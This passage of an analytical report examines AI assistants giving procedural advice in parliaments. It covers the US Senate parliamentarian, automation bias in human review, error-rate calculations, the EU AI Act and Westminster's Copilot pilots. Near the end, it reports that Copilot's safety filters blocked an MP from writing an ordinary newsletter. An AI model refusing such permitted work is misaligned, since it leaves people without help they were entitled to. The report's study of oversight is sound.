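Better advice would not have changed these results, because the majority already knew the advice. But the advice they received did affect how they acted. Open reversals are uncommon. Padilla (2025), in *Overturning the Senate Parliamentarian*, counted six in the 30 years before May 2025. Presiding officers have also occasionally ignored advice. For example, Vice Presidents Hubert Humphrey and Nelson Rockefeller both ruled against the parliamentarian from the chair (Ballotpedia, *Senate Parliamentarian*).

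More often the majority adapts to the advice. In May 2026 MacDonough advised that $1 billion for White House security, partly connected with a new ballroom, did not belong in a budget bill that could pass by simple majority. Republicans then revised the text. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate parliamentarian deals blow to $1-billion security proposal for White House* (2026) notes that senators rarely if ever ignore such advice when preparing this kind of bill. In June President Trump demanded that Thune fire her. Thune refused to criticise her and said her rulings "break both ways", according to Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026).

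It is unclear whether senators would show the same respect for software. MacDonough has held the post since 2012 and has disappointed both parties, which gives each some reason to trust her. An assistant with a long public record might earn similar trust. But a majority that disliked the parliamentarian's advice could also look for an assistant that gave a more favorable answer and cite it as a second opinion. A change to an assistant's instructions might also attract no attention, whereas the dismissal of a parliamentarian would be front-page news.

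### Software that tracks motions or presides

Some people expect software to help run meetings as well as give advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentarians*, Crowder predicted in 2023 that AI would track motions and speaking time, and would show the presiding officer a message whenever somebody broke a rule. Crowder is an American professional parliamentarian, a term that here covers people who advise associations and other ordinary meetings as well as legislatures, so his evidence comes from a different setting than that of parliamentary clerks.

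He also tested GPT-4, which scored 90% on past questions from a membership exam for parliamentarians. But when he asked ChatGPT to chair a meeting in which he played all the members, it mishandled almost every motion, though it ruled adequately on the points of order that followed. Today's models would probably do much better, but the test suggests that knowing the rules is a different skill from keeping track of a meeting. A rule model that recorded the pending motions could help with keeping track.

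The Senate's sitting of 21 May 2025 included both steps that software could take and steps that it could not settle.

| Step in the sitting | What software could do |
|---|---|
| End each vote after 15 minutes, once Thune had set that limit | Do it automatically |
| Refuse Schumer's point of order because another was pending | Apply the rule from a list of pending business |
| Keep track of Schumer's repeated motions to recess or adjourn | Record each one and show what comes next |
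| State that the Senate had never considered a question | Search for earlier decisions, but not settle which ones count as the same question |
| Decide whether California's waivers qualified for the fast procedure | Set out the arguments on each side |

Even the second step led to a dispute. Schumer appealed the refusal of his point of order, and the Senate tabled his appeal by 51 votes to 46. A mechanical step can therefore become contested as soon as a member objects.

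Crowder expected software to detect indecorous language as well, starting with particular words and later including remarks that suggest bad motives. Presiding officers often let a borderline remark pass, especially if nobody objects, as happened with Nicolle Flint's farewell speech in Australia. A warning that only the chair can see would preserve this choice. If all the members could see it, they might demand a ruling every time.

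Crowder's boldest prediction is that software for remote meetings will be able to replace the person chairing a meeting. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American associations use, a meeting can discipline its presiding officer. Crowder thought that software would carry out such a vote by transferring control of the meeting to somebody else. A reasonable argument for this is that a chair who faces removal has a motive to refuse to hold the vote, while a program could put the motion to the meeting whenever the written conditions were met. But members might disagree about whether the conditions had been met, and then a deputy with no stake in the result would be a better judge than either the chair or the program.

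Contested rulings also need somebody who can answer for them. Chiocchetti said similarly that anyone who reads a new regulation must be able to find out who decided on it and hold them to account. Members could vote to overturn a program's ruling, as they can a Speaker's, but they could not question the program's motives or remove it from office for bias. A workable rule might let software carry out routine steps until a member objects, and then require the presiding officer to rule and give reasons.

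## What makes human review of automated advice effective

If a clerk passes on an automated assistant's answer without checking it and the presiding officer trusts the clerk, the officer can give a fully reasoned ruling that only repeats that answer. The Australian House of Representatives tells users to check its chatbot's answers, and the UK Parliament holds staff responsible for reviewing the questions its similarity feature lists. Neither has published evidence of how well people do this checking. The experiments below come from courts, schools, hospitals and the military, so they can only suggest how clerks would perform.

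### Conditions for a meaningful decision

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person overseeing a system needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer with full powers and a good grasp of the subject still fails the last condition if they will not make the effort to check.

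For procedural advice, a parliament could turn these conditions into tests.

| Condition | How a parliament could test it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can see the sources | Open a sample of answers and check that each link leads to the right passage, in the version then in force |
| The reviewer has the skill to disagree | Have clerks answer some questions without the assistant, and have senior colleagues mark them |
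| The reviewer has the time to disagree | Compare the minutes available with the minutes that a full check takes |
| The reviewer has the authority to disagree | Check that the job description says so and that rejecting an answer needs nobody's permission |
| The reviewer answers for the result | Record who approved the advice |
| The reviewer sometimes changes the answer | Count the changes, and plant wrong answers to see how many the reviewer catches |

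Several of these tests adapt suggestions in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS wrote the checklist for self-assessment of systems that make or recommend decisions about individuals, and does not offer it as proof of legal compliance.

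If a clerk never changes the automated assistant's answers, the answers may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading them. Counting changes can't distinguish these cases, but planting errors in some answers and checking whether the clerk corrects them can.

The conditions also apply differently to the clerk and the presiding officer. A Speaker in the chair rarely has time to read the sources, so the clerk has to check the advice, and the Speaker then decides whether to follow it. If the assistant's answer appears on the Speaker's screen before the clerk has seen it, a clerk who disagrees has to talk the Speaker out of it, which is harder than advising first.

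Naming somebody as responsible does not give that person a real choice. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. A clerk who has to approve a hundred answers in a morning might feel much the same. Reminders about responsibility may not help either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which telling users that the final decision was theirs made no difference, but showing them separate ratings instead of one overall score helped.

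### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias takes two forms. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a clerk trusts advice that a rejected motion may be brought back because the link to Hansard works. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a member of the Table Office misses a repeated question because the similarity feature did not list it. Omission errors are harder to study in a parliament because they leave little evidence.

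In *Bias in the Loop*, Kern and Kreuter report an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The problem of extra work is acute in procedural advice, because a clerk can accept an answer in a second but may need an afternoon with old volumes of Hansard to refute it.

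Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands, using predictions of teachers' performance. In the first two experiments, participants showed no automation bias, following an algorithm no more than a human expert. In the second, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants showed neither bias in a third experiment, which took place soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them more careful. In a parliament, a clerk might too readily accept automated advice that a point of order is groundless if the member who raised it has a reputation for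 wasting time.

More recent work also suggests that people do not usually accept automated advice blindly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment measured only commission errors.

Even experts can miss errors in automated advice. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them the score came from either a person or AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective mark if they had been told it came from AI, even though they had the work in front of them and could have marked it themselves.

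Lawyers have also failed to check automated advice in real cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes courts penalising lawyers for citing authorities that did not exist or did not support the argument, and reports that the documented cases include judges' own orders. In a US federal case from October 2026, the person who wrote the filings conceded that some of the legal points in them came from Westlaw's AI tool and that he or she had not checked them. These cases give no error rate, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers checked properly, but they show that professional duties and the threat of penalties are not always enough to make lawyers check.

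### Reviewing court files in Los Angeles

The closest comparison with a clerk's work is the review of default judgments in a Los Angeles court. A creditor can ask for a default judgment when a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, and the court's attorneys check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. They have about four minutes for each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

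The researchers built an assistant that advises whether each requirement has been met and quotes the passages it relies on. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster than unaided students and, on average across requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the researchers checked every kind of requirement where the assistant erred and found a few cases in which assisted students accepted a wrong recommendation that unaided students got right.

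The assistant helped most when students had to find a fact in a long file. Accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%. Finding which version of a standing order applied in 1961 is a similar task. The assistant helped less with work that needed more reasoning. To check who owned a debt, students had to follow it from one buyer to the next, and they missed half of the defective cases with or without the assistant. With only six defective cases, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about procedural advice, where the hard part is often deciding whether a precedent applies.

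Clerks would bring more experience than students who had just learned the task. But they would often have less than ten minutes, and no checklist of requirements for an unusual motion.

### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely far too much on human review. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

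His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. A nominal signature satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, as when American judges detained defendants who were recommended for release on the basis of a risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The task is also awkward, since an agency that adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

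His second objection is that if review does not work, promising it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it. After facial recognition led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. A parliament would do the same if it released an unreliable assistant with a notice that clerks must verify its answers, then blamed a clerk when the assistant's advice led to a wrong ruling.

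Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that let judges consider risk scores. The court upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool is useful only if it can change decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so. A parliament that describes its assistant as "only a research aid" should expect to be asked whether the assistant changes decisions and, if so, whether it is good enough to.

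*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) supports the second objection. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, people considered a machine's decisions less fair than a human judge's. The gap disappeared if a human reviewed the machine's recommendation, even when the human scrutinised it very little. Members of a parliament might likewise accept automated advice because a clerk's name is on it.

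The first objection is more open to dispute. The Los Angeles students improved with the assistant's help and caught most of its errors. Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement, while few deferred to it. These are the officials' own accounts, and people do not always know how much advice has influenced them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. A clerk who knows what a member wants to achieve has a similar advantage.

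Green's evidence is also mostly about predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A clerk, however, can check the assistant's quotation against the standing order, though this will not settle whether an old ruling applies.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants institutions to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to obtain public approval. A tool's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. On this test, software could count the days for objecting to most instruments with little supervision. People should decide whether a motion is the same "in substance" as an earlier one, because that needs much more discretion, and software should be involved only where research has shown that it helps. This seems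 a sound division for parliaments. In its checklist, the EDPS similarly advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### How many errors reach the chair

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 procedural questions in a year and gets 5% of them wrong. A clerk reviews every answer before it goes to the presiding officer. These figures are invented.

If N is the number of questions, e the share of wrong answers and c the share of those that reviewers catch, the number of errors that reach the chair is

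N × e × (1 − c)

An assistant that gives 1,000 answers with a 5% error rate gets 50 wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of those errors instead of 30%, the number that get through falls from 35 to 10.

| Situation | Wrong answers from the assistant | Share caught | Errors that reach the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewers with enough time | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| The same office after some loss of skill | 50 | 60% | 20 |
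| Hurried or unskilled reviewers | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| A better assistant, skilled reviewers | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| A better assistant, unskilled reviewers | 20 | 30% | 14 |

When the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, twice as many errors get through. The last row shows that a better model may not solve the problem. The assistant in that row makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the original one, yet more mistakes reach the chair than when the office had skilled reviewers. Clerks could plausibly lose skill in this way if the assistant did most of the work that gives them practice, although the medical evidence on this is mixed.

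Reviewers can also reject correct answers. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 950 correct answers, they would add 19 errors, nearly twice as many as the skilled reviewers let through. A parliament that measures only how many errors its clerks catch would miss the errors they add.

The real error rate could be well above 5%. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the Stanford test of commercial legal research tools found invented or unsupported content in 17% to 33% of answers. In the newer *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best model met every requirement in only 42.9% of tasks, though models often earned substantial partial credit. Those tasks required long research, so many questions about standing orders would be easier.

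An office could measure its catch rate by planting wrong answers, but it would need quite a lot of them. If clerks caught 16 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%, which covers the first two rows. If they caught 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Somebody would have to remove the planted answers before any reached the chair.

### Ways to present the advice

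The catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer sees. The simplest design returns sources without an answer. Worledge and her colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A procedural assistant could similarly return three standing orders with the important words marked. The clerk would have to draw the conclusion, which would keep the clerk in practice, but the clerk would still not be shown any exception that the search missed.

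A second design, used by the assistant in Los Angeles, gives an answer with links to the supporting passages. The model first selects quotations, ordinary software looks for them in the court file, and the model then writes its explanation only from the quotations the software found. Worledge and colleagues chose this method because earlier research suggested that people rely too much on free-form explanations, but less so if they can check the evidence.

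Links help most with catching crude errors, and software can do some of that checking. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports a test of AI models on legal briefs with planted citation errors. The models reliably found cases that did not exist, but did not reliably find wrong page references or misrepresented contents. The model that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Such a checker would probably miss an answer that cites the right page of the March 2019 ruling but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

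The EDPS's checklist suggests showing a confidence score with each output. This could do more harm than good if the score comes from the model's own estimate. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked chatbots about Indian contract law and measured their rate of high-confidence errors, meaning wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules from before an amendment, the same mistake as citing a superseded standing order. A clerk who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed these high-confidence errors.

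In a third design, clerks record their own view before they see the assistant's answer. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after making a preliminary decision of this kind. Wrong advice can still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 experts estimate the share of tumour cells in samples. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. A written first view would at least let a senior clerk see when this had happened.

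A second reader can help with novel cases. The EDPS recommends that at least two people check high-stakes decisions independently, and that the institution have a procedure for settling disagreements. In the invented example, a second reader who caught 60% of the remaining errors would cut them from 10 to 4. This assumes that the two readers miss different things. If both learned procedure from the same manual, they may overlook the same exception. A second reader who sees that the first has approved the advice may also read it less carefully. The office also needs to define a novel case, for example as any question on which the assistant finds either no ruling or conflicting rulings.

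Finally, the assistant can decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it declined 150 of the 1,000 questions, including 30 of the 50 it would have got wrong. Skilled reviewers would then let through 4 errors instead of 10, but clerks would have to research 150 questions from the beginning. Abstention works only if the assistant can identify its doubtful answers, and the research on confidence suggests that some models do this badly. When the assistant finds no ruling, it should report only that, and not that no rule exists.

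| Design | Evidence from outside parliaments | Best use in a parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Sources without an answer | Faster reading with AI highlighting, in an experiment with law students | During a sitting, and in training |
| Answer with linked passages | Better accuracy and speed, in an experiment with law students | Routine questions before a sitting |
| Clerk's view recorded first | Some experiments found better use of advice, but wrong advice still overturned correct views | Difficult questions, with at least an hour to spare |
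| Second reader for novel cases | Recommended by the EDPS, but not part of the experiments described here | Rulings likely to become precedents |
| Abstention by the assistant | Tests of models, which do not show how reviewers respond | Any question with missing or conflicting sources |

### Fitting the review to the time available

A clerk who has ten seconds to whisper a reply cannot check a page of prose with six citations. In the study of tumour samples, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors more severe. During a sitting, a procedural assistant should therefore return only the exact text in force or a note that clerks have already reviewed. If it finds neither, it should report that immediately.

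The presiding officer can often gain time by promising to return to a point of order, as the President of Victoria's Legislative Council did in 2016. Even half an hour would let one clerk read the earlier rulings while another looked for an exception. But a ruling can't always wait, because some objections serve no purpose once the House has voted.

When there are several days before a debate, the office can combine the slower designs. One clerk writes down a view, compares it with the assistant's answer and opens every source, then passes novel questions to a colleague. The second reading would add little time. If each of the 1,000 questions took 15 minutes, reviewing them would take 250 hours a year. A 30-minute second reading of the 50 most novel questions would add 25 hours, or 10%.

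Clerks can do some of the review work in the days before a sitting. If they expect an objection to a controversial motion, they can prepare two notes, one for each likely form of the objection, and load both into the assistant. During the sitting, the assistant then retrieves a note that a person has already judged. The clerk at the Table would still have to handle any objection that nobody predicted.

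### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

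These duties cover most of the conditions for a meaningful decision. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and awareness of automation bias does not eliminate it. DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends the EDPS's checklist to companies because the hard part is turning the legal concept into a process that people can carry out and prove. Planting errors for reviewers to find and testing reviewers without the system would provide some of that proof.

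Procedural advice seems to fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. The nearest entry in its list covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. A procedural assistant does much the same for a clerk, but a parliament deciding its own procedure is not a judicial authority. Another entry covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, but this does not include members' votes on a motion. The classification could be less clear where a parliament acts like a court, for example when it decides challenges to an election result. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which would be a second reason not to apply the high-risk duties to a feature that only lists similar questions.

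The duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The parliaments in London, Canberra and Gibraltar are outside the EU, but any parliament could adopt Article 14 voluntarily through its own guidelines.

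A requirement for a stop button would be useful to a legislature only if the House could continue without the system. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* that the constitutional principle of continuity, under which public authorities must be able to function without interruption, limits how far a parliament may automate its processes or replace its staff. A clerk who switches off a faulty assistant during a sitting must be able to answer the next point of order without it.

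## Rules and governance within parliaments

A parliament must decide who chooses the documents an automated assistant searches, approves its instructions, signs the contract with its supplier and has the authority to switch it off if it is faulty. A legislature controls its own business, so no outside body will normally settle this, and several people inside have a claim to these powers.

The clerk's department can recognise a correct answer but may not recognise a security flaw. The digital service can run the software, but its staff cannot judge whether a ruling from 1912 still applies. A committee of members can propose changes to the standing orders, which could bind members in a way that officials' instructions cannot. The presiding officer relies on the advice and often oversees the administration.

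Political control of the assistant's content would be risky. The governing party often has a majority on committees and could use it to remove an inconvenient ruling from the assistant's sources. Speakers have a personal interest in how the assistant describes their own rulings. A sensible division of responsibility would have a committee set the assistant's purpose in public, a senior clerk answer for its sources and answers, and the digital service handle the technical work. If the clerk published every change to the sources or instructions, members of all parties could object.

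Parliaments have organised their general use of AI in several ways. The Italian Senate centralised responsibility for developing and running AI systems in one office that answers to the Secretary General. In the United Arab Emirates, a 2024 decree set up an AI team in the Federal National Council. Alnuaimi describes a plan in which successful experiments go through acceptance testing before senior managers approve their launch. According to *AI generative software*, a published exchange about access to documents, the European Parliament's IT directorate sent a note on AI guidelines to a working party of the Bureau, the group of senior members that runs the administration.

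### Independence from governments and suppliers

Parliamentary privilege is the legal protections that let a legislature work without outside interference. At Westminster it includes freedom of speech in proceedings and each House's control over its own affairs. A government regulator with the power to inspect a procedural assistant could undermine both. Its inspectors might see which rulings the opposition had looked up before trying to defeat a government bill. The regulator could also hurt one side more than the other by ordering the assistant's withdrawal on the morning of a close vote.

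But if a parliament refuses all outside scrutiny, only the parliament itself can check its use of AI. One compromise is to adopt a government's standards without giving the government access to the system. According to the IPU's list of parliamentary rules, the department that serves the Australian Senate follows a government agency's policy when preparing its statement on AI. Davies suggests that the UK Parliament could apply a government framework from April 2026 that calls for evidence of benefits instead of assumed efficiencies. Another option is oversight by an independent regulator such as the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

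Parliaments can also come to depend on the executive for access to a supplier's model. The European Parliament told ICCL that it had no direct contract for the language model behind its archive chatbot. It used Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud service, under a contract held by the Commission. ICCL concludes that Amazon is in control, and criticises the Parliament for opening the chatbot to the public without a risk assessment or a data protection assessment. A historical archive raises few concerns about secrecy. A procedural assistant on the same terms would be more worrying, because the Parliament would depend on a contract held by the body it is supposed to scrutinise, and members' questions would pass through the service supplied under that contract.

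The European Parliament's planned platform for members and staff, the EPGenAI Hub, lets users choose a model according to how sensitive the task is. The Next Web reports that some models, such as Meta's Llama and Mistral Small, run on the Parliament's own systems, while more powerful ones, such as ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, run outside. A supplier can't suddenly withdraw an in-house model, but such a model is usually weaker and makes more work for the Parliament's technicians. TechRadar's *EU Parliament bans AI use on government work devices* reports that the Parliament has also turned off the AI features built into the devices it issues to staff, because some of them send data to outside servers.

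### What the international guidelines recommend

Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024) compiled *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad. Twenty-two experts from 16 countries drafted its 40 guidelines. Parliamentary staff and the IPU's innovation centre wrote the IPU's similarly titled *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024), published that December. Both documents are advisory. The IPU expects parliaments to adapt its text, and the Foundation's experts offer theirs as a basis for parliaments to write their own rules.

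Both call for human oversight. Fitsilis and colleagues add that decision makers should keep their autonomy, and that a parliament should be able to explain a system to different audiences. For a procedural assistant, this might mean one explanation for the clerk who checks an answer and a simpler one for the member whose amendment the assistant classified as out of order.

The IPU recommends transparency and accountability in general terms, and its *Ethical principles* also advises each parliament to adopt its own code of ethics and apply it when developing and using AI systems. The Foundation's experts are more specific about documentation. They want AI decisions to be traceable and justifiable, and one guideline covers keeping records of AI-related activities.

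The IPU advises parliaments to start with small pilots that have clear benefits and manageable risks. Fitsilis and colleagues recommend assessing the effects on fundamental rights, and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *AI guidelines for parliaments* lists "agreeing minimum accuracy levels" among its guidelines on system design. This guideline is probably the most useful one for a procedural assistant, because a parliament that follows it must decide before launch how accurate the assistant needs to be. Being right 90% of the time might be acceptable for finding background material but not for advising the chair. No parliament appears to have published such a minimum for procedural advice.

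### Rules for staff and advice for members

Parliaments' own rules are stricter for staff than for members.

| Parliament | Staff | Members |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Must label AI-assisted work and keep sensitive information out of public tools | No duty to disclose the use of AI |
| Canadian House of Commons | Guidelines on responsible use since June 2024 | Practical guidance since May 2025 |
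| Italian Chamber of Deputies | Code of conduct since April 2024, including compulsory training | A committee's principles for AI projects, open to discussion |
| UK Parliament | Guidance on risks and opportunities | Guidance intended as a source of advice |

A parliament can instruct its staff because it employs them, but members answer to voters, and officials have little power over how members prepare a speech or an amendment. According to TechCentral.ie, the European Parliament may have to amend its Rules of Procedure before it can require its members to disclose AI use, and its constitutional affairs committee would have to consider the change.

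The European Parliament's administration is preparing new guidelines. According to AGI, Secretary-General Alessandro Chiocchetti summarized them in three points, which are disclosing the use of AI, never putting sensitive material into a public tool, and checking everything before sending it on. The Parliament has also adopted a resolution calling for human oversight of AI in EU institutions, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is a political statement and does not itself require members to disclose anything.

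Even a binding disclosure rule would do little about procedural advice. Clerks who saw a label on an amendment would know to check its citations, but a member who drops a motion because a chatbot wrongly called it out of order submits nothing that could carry a label.

In Canada, a working group with subcommittees on subjects such as member services and "guardrails" has led the House of Commons' work on AI since April 2024. *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada* (Lindia, 2025) reports that the House also monitors network traffic anonymously to learn which AI tools people use. This data does not show whether the tools' answers are right. Surveys at staff events found that positive attitudes to AI rose from 60% in May 2024 to 74% in April 2025, though some employees still worried about their jobs.

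The Italian Chamber's code makes risk analysis mandatory and sets requirements for handling data, listing use cases and designing systems. The Italian Senate's briefing summarises the code and includes the principles that a committee of deputies adopted. Under one principle, both those who choose an AI system and those who use it are responsible for their decisions. This answers part of Ben Green's objection that human review shifts blame onto the operator. Under another, Parliament must acquire the information and rights it needs to explain how its systems work. This requirement belongs in the contract, since a supplier may refuse to provide the information later.

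The Chamber has also built some limits into its software. DepuChat, a chatbot about deputies' work, uses only official data, links to its sources and declines unrelated questions. A second chatbot, which helps deputies study bills, answers only from the Chamber's briefings and witnesses' written evidence. Deputies cannot ignore these limits as they might a guideline, but they can still use ChatGPT instead.

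### Four project pipelines at Westminster

Davies warned in April 2026 that the UK Parliament risked running four project pipelines at once. The first is for AI projects, and the second is for digitisation under the Commons' savings programme, which may also include AI. The third runs through the digital service's seven "value streams", or areas of work. The fourth is "citizen development", in which staff outside the digital service build their own tools.

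A procedural assistant could come into use through any of these routes. Citizen development is the least obvious, but it may be the quickest. In one pilot, staff set up an assistant in Microsoft's Copilot to answer questions about the staff handbook, and Davies reports that it worked and was fairly straightforward to use. A clerk could probably do the same with the standing orders in an afternoon, before any board knew about it.

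Each value stream has an oversight board, alongside an AI strategy group and an Information and Digital Board. Members contribute through the Speaker's Steering Group on AI in Parliaments and the committees that deal with the House's services. Davies calls fitting the four pipelines into this structure "a considerable leap of synthesis". Her paper does not name the body that would approve a procedural assistant. The steering group could reasonably consider the assistant's purpose and its effect on members, but somebody would still have to be responsible for its answers.

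### Davies's eight questions

Davies has drafted an evaluation plan that the digital service, the future users and a manager from the users' team can discuss together. The plan is based on interviews with secretaries general in 2025. The table shortens her questions and adds invented answers for a procedural assistant.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What problem are we trying to solve? | New clerks take too long to find rulings on amendments |
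| Do we need AI, or could we change the process? | Try a better index first |
| How much time do the staff have, and when will they be busy? | Two hours a week, and none just before a recess |
| Who leads on each side, and who settles disputes? | A clerk and a developer, with a named manager above them |
| How long could it take, and what could delay it? | Six months, or eighteen if old rulings need scanning again |
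| When can we change course, and how might the project end? | Launch it, keep only the search, or close it |
| What will we tell people about its purpose and cost? | Publish the test results and the yearly bill |
| Where might we disagree, and what is Plan B? | Over how to mark incomplete answers; keep the manual index |

Asking the second question might have saved the Table Office months, since it abandoned its editing tool and applied fewer rules to parliamentary questions instead. The last question is useful because developers and clerks can honestly disagree about whether a project has succeeded. If an assistant finds the right standing order but misses an exception, a developer may count the search as a success while a clerk counts the answer as wrong. Such disagreements are much easier to settle before anyone has seen the results.

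Davies was trying out the plan in each value stream and also intended to use it to review several recent projects. Her paper reports no results. The plan is mainly for starting and managing projects, so it sets no minimum accuracy and does not require logs, or new tests when a supplier changes the model. A procedural assistant would need separate rules for accuracy, logging and retesting.

### Why the UK Parliament paused Copilot

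Copilot can answer questions from an organisation's own files. Late in the trial of the full version, the UK Parliament found that users might gain access to material they should not see, because of how Copilot uses links to shared documents. It paused the full rollout to check old permissions and make sure Copilot would not reveal, for example, privileged information. Davies does not report an actual leak.

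An invented example shows how this could happen. In 2021 a clerk writes a confidential note about a member's planned amendment and sends one colleague a link that anyone in the organisation can open. Nobody else receives the link, so in practice the note stays private. Five years later, the clerk has long forgotten the link. A researcher does nothing wrong by asking an AI assistant about similar amendments, but the assistant treats the link as permission to quote the note.

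A procedural assistant should therefore search only documents that clerks have approved, rather than everything its user could open. Clerks' notes about past advice would make the assistant more helpful, but these notes belong in a separate corpus that only clerks can search.

Parliament continued the project after the pause. It began an "early adoption" stage in April 2026, aiming for 1,000 active users a year later, and is asking teams to manage their information better.

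Copilot's safety filters block requests that look like political advocacy or attempts to influence elections, and they stopped an MP from writing a newsletter. Parliament is investigating this with Microsoft. A similar filter might block a request to explain how to amend a bill on election spending. The member would then go without advice because of a supplier's policy that the House had no part in making.

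### Controls for a procedural assistant

The guidelines and the experience at Westminster suggest eight controls. Parliaments have documented some of them for AI in general, but no parliament appears to have published a full set for procedural advice.

| Control | What it should involve | What parliaments have documented |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A senior clerk who can correct or suspend the assistant | One office for AI in the Italian Senate and one team in the UAE's council |
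| Dated corpus | A public list of sources, with the date of each update | Partly: Australia dates its standing orders, and Gibraltar gives a starting year for Hansard |
| Clerks' test set | Past questions with answers that clerks have agreed | No published example for procedure |
| Retesting | The same test before a new model goes live | One parliament tested a replacement after its supplier switched off a model |
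| Logs | The question, answer, passages and model version | The UAE's council wants to be able to explain each output; no published procedural log |
| Error reports | A simple way to report mistakes, and public corrections | Partly: Bahrain's use case would save failed queries |
| Confidential queries | Limits on who can see what members ask | Partly: the European Parliament runs some models on its own systems |
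| Working fallback | Sources and staff that can replace the assistant | The Commons Table Office still uses its older search tools |

Retesting matters because a model with a higher overall score can still make new mistakes. Suppose clerks have written 200 test questions, and the old model gets 180 right and the new one 184. The new model may have corrected 12 of the old model's errors but missed 8 questions the old one got right. Clerks who have learned where the old model goes wrong will not expect those 8 errors, so they should read them before the new model goes live.

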